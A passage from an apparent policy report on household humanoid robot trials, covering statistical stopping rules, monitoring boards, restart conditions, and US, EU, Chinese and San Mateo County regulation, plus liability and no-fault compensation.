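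A register of robot accidents in homes has to depend on the news because OSHA seldom investigates there, and two websites can repeat the same false story. In August 2026, a widely shared video of a Unitree robot attacking people turned out to be a marketing stunt by a team in Indonesia, according to 新浪新闻's *宇树机器人在中国“失控打人”？* (2026).

A registry could avoid most of these problems if developers sent it their trial reports directly, including the monthly reports that list only robot-hours. It would then have the software version for every event and the robot-hours needed to turn each count into a rate. News reports would still be useful for checking whether a developer had left something out.

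## Setting rules for stopping and restarting

Injury reports protect the people in a trial only if somebody acts on them. A developer that waits for an injury before deciding how to respond will decide under pressure, with money at stake and an incentive to treat the injury as a one-off. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, complain that clinical trial protocols often leave these decisions vague or omit them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing such protocols, says researchers should explain in advance when they will check the data, what would make them stop, and who makes the final decision.

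### Three levels of stopping

The protocol needs separate rules for stopping one robot, for pausing a task or a software version in every home, and for ending the trial. If one robot has a loose wrist joint, the other 99 don't need to be switched off for it, but a dangerous fault in the model is a reason to switch off every robot because they all run the same model.

| Level | Triggers | Who may restart |
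|---|---|---|
| One robot | A hardware fault, a gap in its log or a household's complaint | The staff member on duty, after an inspection |
| One task, in every home | A class 2 injury, a near miss that could have been class 3 or 4, or the same near miss in two homes | The monitoring board |
| One software version, which usually means the whole fleet | Any of the single events described below, or a dangerous event that staff cannot yet tie to one task | The monitoring board |
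| The trial | A death that the robot caused, a second class 3 injury, no known cause 90 days after a fleet-wide stop, or a false safety report | Nobody: the developer has to apply for a new trial |

Any one of these events should stop the whole fleet, whatever the statistics show: a death or severe injury that a robot may have caused, a robot ignoring a stop command or exceeding its speed cap, an outsider taking control of a robot, or tampering with safety records. The stop takes effect immediately, with no meeting required, and every robot goes to its safe position.

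One event can be enough because some injuries have few other explanations. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, gives the example of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction that a reviewer can link to a drug from a single case. Heart attacks in older patients are harder to interpret because some patients would have had one anyway, so researchers have to compare groups. In a home trial, a single case of a finger crushed in a gripper can similarly be linked to the robot. As with heart attacks, the cause is harder to establish if an 80-year-old breaks her hip in the hallway while the robot folds towels in the next room. The fleet should stop after either injury, because staff may need a day or two to find out whether the robot was involved.

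The limits on injury rates help determine when a trial should end for good. In a 52,000-hour trial, a robot that just meets the example limit of one severe injury per million robot-hours has a 5% chance of causing at least one severe injury and about a 0.1% chance of causing two or more. One severe injury could therefore be bad luck, and the trial can resume if staff find and fix the cause. A second is strong evidence that the robot does not meet the limit. If the limit for deaths is one per 10 million hours, a robot that just meets it has a 0.5% chance of killing anyone during the trial, so the trial should end if the robot causes a single death.

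When staff don't know how far a fault extends, they should start with the widest stop that might be necessary. After the fall over the rug in week 9, nobody could tell at first whether the cause was the basket or the way the robot walks. Pausing only the laundry would have left nine robots walking with what might have been the same fault.

A trial can also end because the robot is not useful enough to justify the risk. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke. Researchers stopped it after 1,151 of the planned 1,400 patients had joined, because it was unlikely to show a benefit. Of the patients who received the intensive treatment, 20.5% recovered well, compared with 21.6% of the others. If households are still redoing most of the chores halfway through the robot trial, there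 is little reason to expose them to another 26,000 robot-hours.

### What a monitoring board does

The FDA describes a monitoring board as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews a trial's data and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The company running the trial appoints and pays the members, but they should not help run the trial or have other significant financial ties to the company. For the household robot, the board could include a robotics engineer, a statistician, an emergency doctor and a home-care worker.

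The developer can join open sessions about recruitment or missing data, but the board's members compare the groups' results in private. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, warns that repeatedly showing interim results to the investigators can affect how they react later. An attendant who hears that the robots have caused very few bruises may watch them less closely. The board should still tell households about new dangers and ask for their consent again.

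The board can often recommend something less drastic than ending the trial. In an African trial of fluid treatment for critically ill children, described in *When enough is enough*, the board could recommend stopping recruitment in one subgroup or dropping one of the treatments. A robot trial's board could similarly recommend withdrawing robots from homes with toddlers while the trial continues in other homes.

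In drug trials, the company makes the final decision. Under that rule, a robot developer could overrule the board it had appointed to check its work. The protocol can prevent this by making pauses automatic and requiring the board's agreement before a restart. Ciolino and colleagues argue that statistical limits should generally guide a board rather than bind it, because the members know things that the statistics leave out. Automatic pauses are compatible with this because the limits set only the latest point at which the robots stop. The members can still stop them sooner and decide what happens after a pause.

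Most reviews will be uneventful. In *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, a study of boards for trials with newborn babies, one member said "nine out of ten trials are straightforward". Members also worried about effects that seemed to come and go as data accumulated, a common cause of false alarms.

### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

In the invented trial, the board compares minor injuries in homes that have a robot with those in homes still waiting for one. Checking often makes the board more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one, just as it does for a developer comparing two versions of a robot.

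Ciolino and colleagues show this with a simulated trial of two equally good treatments. About 41% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients had done well on one treatment and 29 of 143 on the other. A gap at least that large would arise by chance only 4.2% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit, so a careless board would have stopped the trial and declared a winner. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but each group was much larger, so a gap at least that large would arise by chance 21% of the time.

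Five checks at the 5% level carry a 14% risk of a false alarm, and more checks raise that risk. Pocock calculates that it reaches 19% with ten checks, 25% with twenty and 53% with a thousand, and a false alarm is certain if the checks never end.

Pocock's solution is to apply the same stricter limit at every check. He illustrates it with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last check, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. That difference would have been significant in a single test at the 5% level, but it did not meet the 1.6% limit for five checks, so Pocock called it "interesting but inconclusive".

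The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are extremely strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. These are the limits for five evenly spaced checks with a total risk of 5%:

| Check | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 4.1% |

O'Brien and Fleming's limits suit claims of benefit, such as a developer's request to skip the rest of a stage because its robots are doing well. A few good weeks are weak grounds for stopping early, and the trial needs the remaining robot-hours to find rare injuries.

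The same limits would be dangerous for harm, because at the first check the board would have to ignore any difference that chance could produce more than once in 200,000 trials. The FDA says boards usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. Missing a danger is worse than pausing needlessly, because it injures people rather than delaying the trial by a few weeks. But if a treatment seems to be helping with something serious, the board may need a more precise estimate of the harm before withdrawing the treatment. For a robot that mostly folds towels, Pocock's limits or even looser ones are reasonable for harm.

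### A running test for moderate injuries

The board should review injuries such as scalds and sprains as they happen, because five checks are too few. It can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible injury rates and lets the board check the result after every injury. Wald published the method in the 1940s, and manufacturers used it for quality control during the Second World War, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

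Suppose that the board considers one moderate (class 2) injury per 10,000 robot-hours tolerable and three unacceptable. Over the whole trial, there would be about five injuries at the tolerable rate and about 16 at the unacceptable rate. Each injury still pauses the task that caused it, and if an attendant is present, the robot also returns to the mock home. The test shows whether the total is too high even if staff have found a separate explanation for every injury.

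If injuries occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of exactly n injuries in T hours is:

e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!

Dividing this chance at the unacceptable rate by the chance at the tolerable rate gives:

3^n × e^(−0.0002T).

Each injury triples this ratio, and each hour without one lowers it slightly. The board accepts a 5% chance of stopping a robot whose rate is tolerable and a 10% chance of passing one whose rate is unacceptable. It therefore stops the fleet when the ratio reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18. Taking logarithms turns this into a simple rule:

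1.0986n − 0.0002T ≥ 2.89

n ≥ (2.89 + 0.0002T) / 1.0986.

The board concludes that the rate is tolerable when the ratio falls to 0.10/0.95, which has a logarithm of about −2.25. If no injuries occur, this takes about 11,300 hours.

| Robot-hours | Expected injuries at the tolerable rate | Expected injuries at the unacceptable rate | Stop at | Tolerable rate supported at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,120 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | Not yet possible |
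| 3,720 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 4 | Not yet possible |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Not yet possible |
| 20,000 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 1 or none |
| 30,000 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 or fewer |
| 50,000 | 5 | 15 | 12 | 7 or fewer |

It is odd to accept a larger chance of missing a dangerous robot than of stopping a tolerable one. For a robot that works around frail people, it would be better to swap the two error rates. This would lower the stopping point at 10,000 hours from five injuries to four, though a fleet without injuries would then need about 14,500 hours, instead of 11,300, to support the conclusion that its injury rate is tolerable.

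The test has no fixed end. If the true rate lies between the two chosen rates, at around 1.8 injuries per 10,000 hours, the score tends neither to rise nor to fall, and the trial may end before the test reaches a decision. The developer should then report the result as undecided and not claim a pass on the grounds that nobody stopped the robot.

### Detecting a rise partway through

Wald's test assumes a constant injury rate, but an update, new memories or less careful residents could change it. Suppose the fleet's only moderate injuries in its first 25,000 hours occur at hours 6,000 and 15,000. The test ends at about 22,200 hours with the conclusion that the rate is tolerable. At 25,000 hours the developer installs an update, and from then on someone is injured every 2,000 hours, or about once a week. If the board stopped testing at 22,200 hours, no statistical alarm will alert it to the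 increase.

The board could keep monitoring until the data cross the stopping line, with no option to declare the robot safe. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) describes a test that works this way. But if the board simply keeps Wald's score running, the earlier good record delays the alarm. By 25,000 hours the score has fallen to −2.80, so it has to rise by 5.69 to reach the stopping line at 2.89.

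A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this delay by keeping the score from falling below zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula that hospitals can use to monitor surgeons. The robot's score falls by 0.0002 each hour, unless it is already zero, and rises by 1.0986 with each injury. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a limit, again 2.89.

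| Robot-hours | Injuries so far | Wald's score, if the test continues | CUSUM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 27,000 | 3 | −2.10 | 1.10 |
| 29,000 | 4 | −1.41 | 1.80 |
| 31,000 | 5 | −0.71 | 2.50 |
| 33,000 | 6 | −0.01 | 3.19 (alarm) |
| 43,000 | 11 | 3.48 (alarm) | Fleet already stopped |

The CUSUM signals after four weekly injuries and Wald's score after nine, so using the CUSUM prevents five injuries. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, likewise found in simulations of surgical results that a CUSUM detected changes in the rate of adverse events better than a widely used chart of running totals.

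Because it reacts faster, the CUSUM also gives more false alarms. At the tolerable rate, it has nearly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm during the 52,000 hours. Raising the limit to 4 reduces that to about 6%, but the alarm in the example would then come after six injuries instead of four. The lower limit is better if an alarm only pauses the trial for a review, but the higher one would make more sense if an alarm ended the trial. The board should use the CUSUM for pauses and keep Wald's test for judging the robot's overall rate.

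### Restrictions short of a full stop

Regulators used to have few options between letting a company carry on and suspending its permit, as California did with Cruise. The state's 2026 rules add intermediate steps. The California DMV can now limit a self-driving company's fleet size, locations and speed, and the weather in which its cars may drive. It can also cut the hours of operation or require a test driver in the car, and it can impose such limits immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. Each has an equivalent for a household robot:

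| Limit on cars | Equivalent for the robot | Problem it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet size | 10 homes instead of 100 | A rare fault that staff need to observe again |
| Location | No kitchens | Burns and spills |
| Speed | A lower cap on arm speed | Hard contacts |
| Weather | Only dry floors and good light | Slips and missed obstacles |
| Hours | Only while the children are at school | Collisions with children |
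| Test driver | The attendant returns | Mistakes that a person can see coming |

Cutting the fleet from 100 homes to 10 prevents about 90% of the injuries, but people in the remaining 10 homes are in as much danger as before. The board should therefore combine a smaller fleet with a limit that makes each robot safer, such as requiring an attendant.

A restriction works only if it covers the cause of the accident. If robots have spilled hot tea on two people, a ban on hot drinks prevents a third scald. But if a robot in the kitchen swung its arm at a resident and nobody knows why, a full stop is safer until staff find the cause, because a robot kept out of the kitchen might do the same thing while making the bed.

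Households should hear about every restriction and the reason for it. When the California DMV restricts or suspends a deployment permit, it requires the company to tell the owners of affected cars. A resident who knows that the robot has been dropping mugs can stand clear when it carries one.

### Conditions for a restart

In California, a company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has addressed the problem. This process relies heavily on the company's own account. A robot trial should resume only after staff have found the cause and tested the fix, someone independent has reviewed both, and the robots have gone back to an earlier stage.

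Suppose the four injuries after the update were all scalds or cuts from dropped mugs. The new version opens its gripper as soon as a person touches the mug, before they have a firm hold. Staff reproduce the fault in the mock home, where the robot drops one mug in 20. They retrain the model to wait for a steady pull, then test the handover again.

Sixty handovers without a drop would rule out the old rate of one in 20, by the rule of three. That is reasonable evidence that the fix helps, but the improvement may still be too small. Staff need 600 handovers without a drop to show that the robot now drops fewer than one mug in 200, a tenfold improvement. They should also check for new faults, since a gripper that waits longer to let go could pull a frail person off balance.

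The independent reviewer then repeats some of the tests, choosing the mugs and the people. If the board approves, handovers restart in three homes with an attendant. Tasks without handovers can restart sooner if the reviewer agrees that the fault could not affect them.

If staff can't find the cause of an injury, it could happen again in any of the 100 homes, so the developer should resist the temptation to call it a freak event and carry on. The trial should restart only if a safeguard outside the model, such as a lidded mug that cannot spill, would prevent the same injury whatever the cause. If no such safeguard exists after 90 days, the trial ends.

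Earlier injuries should still count after a restart. If the board reset the CUSUM to zero each time, at least two more injuries could occur after every restart without triggering an alarm. Restarting the CUSUM at half its limit (1.45) is stricter, because two injuries within about 3,800 hours would stop the fleet again. Wald's test should keep its full count after a restart.

### Can bad luck stop a good robot?

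Some tests that monitor continuously can raise an alarm after a single event if it happens early enough, so developers may object that these rules will punish them for chance events. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, think an alarm after one event is inappropriate in vaccine monitoring and suggest requiring a minimum of three to six. In one of their designs, for a vaccine that doubled the risk of a side effect, requiring at least six events raised the chance of detecting the problem from 92.1% to 94.8% and shortened the average wait for an alarm by about 6%. This works because giving up the earliest alarms lets monitors use a lower limit later without causing more false alarms overall.

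The running-total test for moderate injuries requires at least three injuries, so two scalds in one week can't trigger it and stop the whole fleet. The same minimum would be indefensible for severe injuries in a trial, because the test couldn't stop the fleet until a third person had suffered a broken hip or worse.

Pausing the fleet after one severe injury also loses little operating time on average if the robot is good. A robot that just meets the limit of one severe injury per million hours has a 5% chance of triggering such a pause in 52,000 robot-hours. A two-week pause of the full fleet loses 4,000 robot-hours, so the average loss is about 200. The objection is stronger against rules that end a trial after one event, so only proven dishonesty or a death the robot caused should end one.

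### Regrading injuries to avoid a stop

At 10,000 hours, the fleet must stop if there have been at least five moderate injuries. A developer with five could keep its robots running by regrading one scald as minor. It could do this without lying, because an injury counts as moderate (class 2) only if it needs a doctor or nurse. An attendant could give the resident a cold compress and tell her she didn't need to see anyone.

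The trial should pay for a medical visit after any injury that a resident wants checked, and an independent doctor should grade the injury without knowing how close the injury count is to the stopping limit. If the evidence fits two grades, the higher one counts. The FDA suggests that boards compare how local staff and central reviewers classify events. If attendants graded 12 injuries as minor and the doctor raised four of them to moderate, the board should recheck every earlier grade.

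Changing the definitions is harder to spot than changing a grade. When the California DMV stopped counting precautionary takeovers, companies could report fewer events without changing their cars. The DMV had a sensible reason, but a developer should not be able to make a similar change during its own trial. If a definition needs correcting, the board should apply the old and new versions to all the data and publish both counts.

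### People who depend on the robot

Stopping the robots suddenly can also hurt people. A man who can't bend down may have cancelled his home help once the robot began picking up his laundry. If all the robots are stopped at once, he may try to pick it up himself and fall, and a count of what the robot did would not include that injury.

His need is a reason to plan for a stop, but it does not justify leaving a dangerous robot running in his home, since he may also be the person least able to get out of its way. Before the trial, staff should ask each household what would happen if the robot stopped tomorrow, and nobody should cancel other help during the early stages. The developer should also pay for a replacement. If 15 of the 100 households need five hours of help a week at $40 an hour, a two-week pause costs:

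15 × 5 × 2 × $40 = $6,000.

That is small compared with the cost of 100 robots, and it weakens the argument that the fleet must restart quickly for the residents' sake. When a fault is limited to one task, such households can also be the first to have the other tasks resumed, with an attendant present.

Staff should stay in touch with households after a trial ends. Ciolino and colleagues describe a trial of an Alzheimer's drug that researchers ended because of signs of liver damage, after 557 people had joined. The researchers stopped the drug immediately but followed participants for another six months to look for lasting harm. After a robot trial, six months of calls and visits could reveal that one resident has a sore back he never reported, or that another has stopped washing his clothes because nobody replaced the robot.

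## Deciding who authorises a trial, enforces its terms and pays for harm

The safeguards in the invented trial, from the speed cap to the six months of follow-up, bind the developer only because it agreed to them. If the developer dismissed the monitoring board halfway through, officials in most places could not make it reinstate the board.

### One robot under three American laws

In the United States, a company can sell a household robot without government safety approval. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can write mandatory standards and pursue recalls, but it has no mandatory standard for household robots. If a voluntary standard would reduce a risk enough and most manufacturers are likely to follow it, the commission must by law rely on that standard. Federal rules on radio equipment and battery transport apply to a robot like NEO, but they don't address the risk of it falling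 on someone.

In a warehouse, the main duty falls on the employer, who must keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, has no standard specifically for robots and doesn't license them. Its inspectors can visit the warehouse and propose fines, but if the employer refuses to switch off a dangerous machine, OSHA must ask a court to order the shutdown. A family that employs its own cleaner or nanny has no such duty, because OSHA doesn't treat households as employers when they hire people for ordinary domestic work.

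An ethics committee must approve a federally funded university trial before the first robot arrives, and can suspend it later. Those rules may not cover a company that pays for its own trial, so a university trial with three robots may face more advance review than a company trial with 10,000.

A robot's purpose can change who must authorise its trial. If the maker intends it to help disabled people eat, it may count as a medical device. A trial would then generally need approval from an ethics committee, and a trial with significant risks would also need approval from the FDA.

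### Europe's new dates

European law requires more work before a robot reaches a home, but it usually doesn't require official approval. The main law will be the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on January 20, 2027. A manufacturer has to assess the risks, design against them, compile a technical file and declare that the machine complies. The law exempts research machines only if they are for temporary use in laboratories, so robots in a trial in 100 kitchens would not be exempt. Lending the robots free probably wouldn't avoid the law either, because supplying a product free in the course of business still counts as making it available on the market.

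If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs one of a machine's safety functions, an outside body must assess the machine, and the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough. A neural network that detects people and stops the robot might trigger this requirement, but a speed cap in ordinary software would not. A developer that freezes its model could argue that the requirement does not apply because the model no longer evolves.

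The AI Act used to apply to such machines alongside machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that lawmakers saw a risk of overlap and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to Section B products. The European Union made the move through a regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on July 27, 2026. KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, describes the change in aSeparate text, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, as a late amendment that long remained contentious.

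The dates changed too:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act rules for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI built into other regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

The European Commission still has to add those requirements to machinery law so that they apply from August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Until then, manufacturers may rely on suitable standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that machinery law has no harmonised standards for AI yet, although its essential safety requirements apply in full. A 42-week trial that began on the day the Machinery Regulation takes effect would end in November 2027, almost nine months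 before the AI requirements for machinery start to apply.

The EU AI Act's provisions on real-world testing cover a household robot only if its AI is high-risk and the member state has chosen to allow such tests. For machinery, high-risk generally means that the law requires an outside assessment. Article 60, the general testing provision, covers Annex III and Section A, so it no longer includes machinery. Section B products fall under *Article 60a*, which requires a willing member state to adopt a framework for the tests, alone or jointly with others. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product reaches the market. That exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, so a developer can't use it for a field trial by calling the trial research.

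A member state writing a framework for robots could start from Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which requires a company to submit a testing plan covering the methods, places, people, duration and monitoring. An authority has to approve the plan, and it can inspect the test without warning and halt it. Testing can last six months, with one possible extension of another six, which the invented trial would need. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan normally counts as approved. That rule is unsuitable for robots because they could enter homes before an official has reviewed the plan.

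### Standards and identities in China

China has concentrated on standards and tracking machines. In early 2026 a committee under its industry ministry released a framework of standards for humanoid robots that covers components, whole machines, applications, and safety and ethics. A framework mostly lists the standards that engineers have to write, and most Chinese national standards are recommendations rather than legal requirements. Following them lets a company show that it took care but doesn't give it permission to run a trial.

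A platform in Beijing gives each humanoid robot its own identity. This would help investigators after an accident such as the kick in Urumqi, where even the robot's model was uncertain. It also helps with recalls, since a robot that one company rents to another can be hard to trace. An identity is most useful if its record also includes the owner, the repairs and every software version with its installation date, because an update can change how a robot behaves without changing its number. But registering a robot gives officials no evidence that it is ready to work near people.

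### San Mateo County's permit

The most direct attempt to require permission comes from San Mateo County, south of San Francisco. On August 11, 2026, its Board of Supervisors unanimously adopted a resolution on humanoid robots in commercial use. The resolution directs the county's legal and administrative staff to draft an ordinance, as KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots for Commercial* explains. It did not immediately require businesses to get permits, although ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) describes permits and emergency switches as "new requirements".

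Before the vote, Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, described the permit he wanted. According to Cartwright, in *County supervisor wants to regulate humanoid robots*, applicants would have to show that their robots have an emergency switch, meet disability-access and sanitation standards, and have no active recall or pattern of catastrophic failure. A trained person would have to supervise each robot on site at all times. A permit fee would help pay for equipment to fight lithium-ion battery fires, which can keep reheating.

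Mueller's other reasons were that humanoids can be unpredictable, could get in the way during an evacuation and might take service jobs, leaving the county with more people to support and less tax revenue. He also wants the data the permits would generate. He told KQED that the legislation was not meant to prohibit the technology or even put guardrails on it, but that is hard to reconcile with requiring a supervisor beside every robot.

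On September 15 San Mateo County's board voted 4–0 to advance an ordinance that would apply only in unincorporated areas, meaning those outside any city, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026). A business would need a permit for a robot that has a rechargeable lithium-ion battery, uses cameras or sensors, and works with some autonomy where workers or the public can go. TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026) adds that the business would have to assess the economic impact and, for each worker it replaces, offer another job with at least equal pay, give 60 days' notice with severance, or pay into a retraining fund. The ordinance was still awaiting final adoption in mid-September and would take effect 30 days after adoption.

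The permit would do little for the invented trial. A private home is not open to the public, although a lawyer might argue that a carer's presence makes it accessible to workers. The definition also depends on the battery, which makes sense for a rule about fires but not for one about injuries such as broken hips. Read literally, it would require a permit for a small floor-cleaning robot in a shop but not for a heavy one that runs on a cable.

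The August proposal for on-site supervision has the opposite problem. On-site supervision is right for the first homes, but if the requirement never ends, a robot can't move on to remote supervision, however good its record. TechSpot does not list this requirement among the September terms.

### Is it too early for rules?

Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who doubted Tau's cleaning service, told KQED that practical humanoids are at least ten years away. Current humanoids are good at walking and backflips, he said, but very poor at motor skills. He partly blames a shortage of data. Language models learned from the equivalent of 100,000 years of data, while the largest dataset for humanoids holds about one year. Even so, Goldberg thinks it's not a bad idea to start thinking about legislation.

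People calling for immediate rules have different worries. Julie Lind of the county's labour council told KQED that she already sees pilots in home cleaning, manufacturing and warehouses, and asked who is accountable when something goes wrong. Richard Seguine, who speaks for a firefighters' union, expects more battery fires. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group Pause AI, welcomed the county's caution but told ABC7 San Francisco that nobody can anticipate enough of what might go wrong, so her group wants to pause development of the most advanced AI.

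Goldberg's estimate of ten years looks too long for particular skills. Figure's robots completed 56% of three chores in homes that were new to them, and a fleet of robot arms reached 97.3% on five tasks at a table. Both results came from a short list of trained tasks, so the estimate is more plausible for a robot that does whatever a household asks. But the shortage of data may not last. The invented trial alone would produce 52,000 robot-hours, or about six years of recordings, although its consent rules would exclude some of them from training.

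A robot can hurt someone even if it does no useful work. The robot that knocked out four of a girl's teeth in Xiangyang was there to entertain. Rules for trials should therefore depend on whether people are within a robot's reach, as some already have been, rather than on how useful the robot is. The rules will cost little if Goldberg is right about the timing, because few companies will need permits soon. If he is wrong, officials will need experience with small trials before the large ones arrive.

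Elmore's objection applies to any rule that only lists known dangers. Running a trial in stages partly answers the objection by limiting how many people an unknown fault can hurt before anyone understands it. A pause on advanced AI would affect far more than robots, and it would not have stopped a robot running a fixed martial-arts routine.

### Four ways to authorise a trial

Governments could leave trials to voluntary standards and lawsuits, require an ethics board's approval, require developers to notify an authority and appear in a public register, or require a permit for each stage of a trial.

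| Design | Expertise | Cost to a small firm | Access to private homes | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards with liability | Good engineers write the standards, but none yet fits a walking robot in a home | Low until someone is hurt | None before a lawsuit | Usually none before an injury |
| Ethics-board review | Strong on consent, often weak on robots | Moderate | Through the consent form | Can withdraw approval, which matters only if a law or contract requires it |
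| Notification with a public register | Little at the authority, but outsiders can examine the plan | Low | None | None, unless the law adds it |
| Staged permit | The authority has to hire engineers or borrow them | High | As a permit condition, if the household agrees | Can suspend the trial immediately |

Liability gives a developer a reason to be careful, but the incentive is weakest for a start-up with few assets. A company with $500,000 in the bank risks only $500,000, even if its robot causes $5 million of harm. Liability also works slowly, because a lawsuit may take years.

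An ethics board would be the best judge of whether a live-in carer can freely refuse to take part in a trial. But few boards could check whether the robot's speed limit is safe if it hits her in the chest, and a developer that pays for its own review can look for a lenient board. The law could reduce both problems by requiring the board to include a robotics engineer and the developer to disclose any earlier rejection.

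The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) banned delivery robots from pavements except for testing under a permit, and set administrative, civil and criminal penalties for violations. Applicants had to post notices along the test route for 20 days, send photographs as proof, and wait while the public commented. San Francisco Public Works had to publish a list of applications. The city later created an office that offers a similar process, with a review fee, for other new technology in public places.

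A register for household trials should copy the published list but not the street notices, because burglars could use the notices to find the robots and cameras. It could give the developer, district, number of homes, chores, software version and current stage, with a link to the safety case. Engineers elsewhere could then point out a missing hazard, though no one would be required to consider their comments.

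The same San Francisco law shows how a permit can prevent a useful trial. It allowed up to three robots per company and nine across the city, limited them to three miles an hour, required a human monitor, and confined them to industrial areas where almost nobody lives. *San Francisco to robots* (Said and Evangelista, 2017) points out that this made it hard to test deliveries to consumers. With three robots each working 20 hours a week, the hypothetical trial would take almost 17 years to reach 52,000 robot-hours.

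Fees can also keep small firms out. Suppose an authority spends $100,000 reviewing a trial and charges the firm that amount. At NEO's price of $20,000, 100 robots cost $2 million, so the fee would add 5%. A start-up with three robots, worth $60,000, would pay more for the permit than for the machines. Charging $1,000 for each home as it joins would cost the start-up $3,000 and still bring in $100,000 from the larger trial. Taxpayers would cover the shortfall when a trial ended early, which is better than giving the authority a financial reason to keep it going.

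Inspecting homes is difficult under any design. American officials generally need a warrant or the resident's consent to inspect a home, and a household should not have to accept surprise visits in return for help with housework. Inspectors can learn most of what they need from the mock home, the robot's logs and the supervisors' control room. For the rest, households can agree in advance to occasional visits by appointment and withdraw that agreement later. The permit should require that enough households agree to visits to provide a fair sample.

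The best arrangement would combine these designs, with stricter rules for more dangerous trials. Tests in a mock home need no permission beyond what workplace law already requires. A trial in up to ten homes, with an attendant always present, could begin once an ethics board has approved it and the developer has entered it in the register, as long as the authority has the power to stop it. The trial should need a permit before the attendant leaves, children or frail adults join, or it grows beyond ten homes. In the invented trial, the authority would have to decide on the first permit by week 12, when 20 more homes are due to join. It would then have records from 1,120 robot-hours to examine.

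The permit should make the protocol legally enforceable, so that a developer who ignored a stopping rule or dismissed the monitoring board would be breaking the law. California could suspend Cruise's driverless cars in 2023 because the company needed its permits to operate, whereas withdrawing a voluntary certificate would have left the cars on the road.

A state or national authority is a better choice than a county. A trial of 100 homes around San Francisco would cross dozens of city and county boundaries, and few counties can afford a robotics engineer. Mueller himself expects state or federal regulation eventually. Until then, a county can require registration and share what it learns. Its fire department will have to respond to battery fires regardless of who regulates the trial.

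### When three parties share the blame

Suppose a householder in the trial forgets to send the robot to its closed room when his sister arrives. The robot detects someone, stops and sends a request for advice to a remote operator employed by an outside contractor. The operator tells it to carry on. The developer's safety gate fails to reject that advice, and the robot walks into the sister, who falls and breaks her hip.

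She could sue the developer over a defective product, the contractor over its employee's mistake, and her brother for carelessness. Suppose a court in California puts her losses at $200,000 ($120,000 for medical bills and lost wages, and $80,000 for pain) and assigns 60% of the blame to the developer, 30% to the contractor and 10% to her brother. If all three can pay, the developer pays $120,000, the contractor $60,000 and her brother $20,000.

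The result changes if somebody can't pay. In California, she can generally collect all of her financial losses from any of the three, but each owes only its own share for pain. If the contractor is bankrupt, she receives:

$120,000 + 0.6 × $80,000 + 0.1 × $80,000 = $176,000.

If the developer fails as well, her brother could owe the full $120,000 plus $8,000, more than six times the amount that matches his share of the blame. His home insurer might refuse to pay if it regards the trial as a business activity and the policy excludes those.

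The developer should therefore take responsibility for its contractors' mistakes and promise to cover any claim against a household, except one arising from deliberate misuse. It profits if the robot succeeds, and it chose both the contractor and the safety gate. If it employed the operator directly, it would normally have to pay for the operator's mistake.

In a warehouse, workers' compensation pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of their lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the employee generally can't sue the employer, but can still sue the company that made the robot.

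Proving a defect may be harder than dividing the cost of the harm. The sister would have to explain what was wrong with a neural network whose records belong to the developer. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It treats software as a product and can hold a manufacturer responsible for defects that its updates introduce. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and, if it refuses, presumes that the product was defective. An American trial can offer something similar by requiring in its contracts that an injured person's lawyer receive the sensor record.

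### Insurance and no-fault compensation

Nobody hurt in a trial should have to win a lawsuit to get a hospital bill paid. A no-fault scheme pays when the robot probably contributed to an injury, even if nobody was careless. The United States already compensates people for certain vaccine injuries this way, using a small tax on each dose. Several European countries require drug trials to carry insurance that pays participants regardless of fault.

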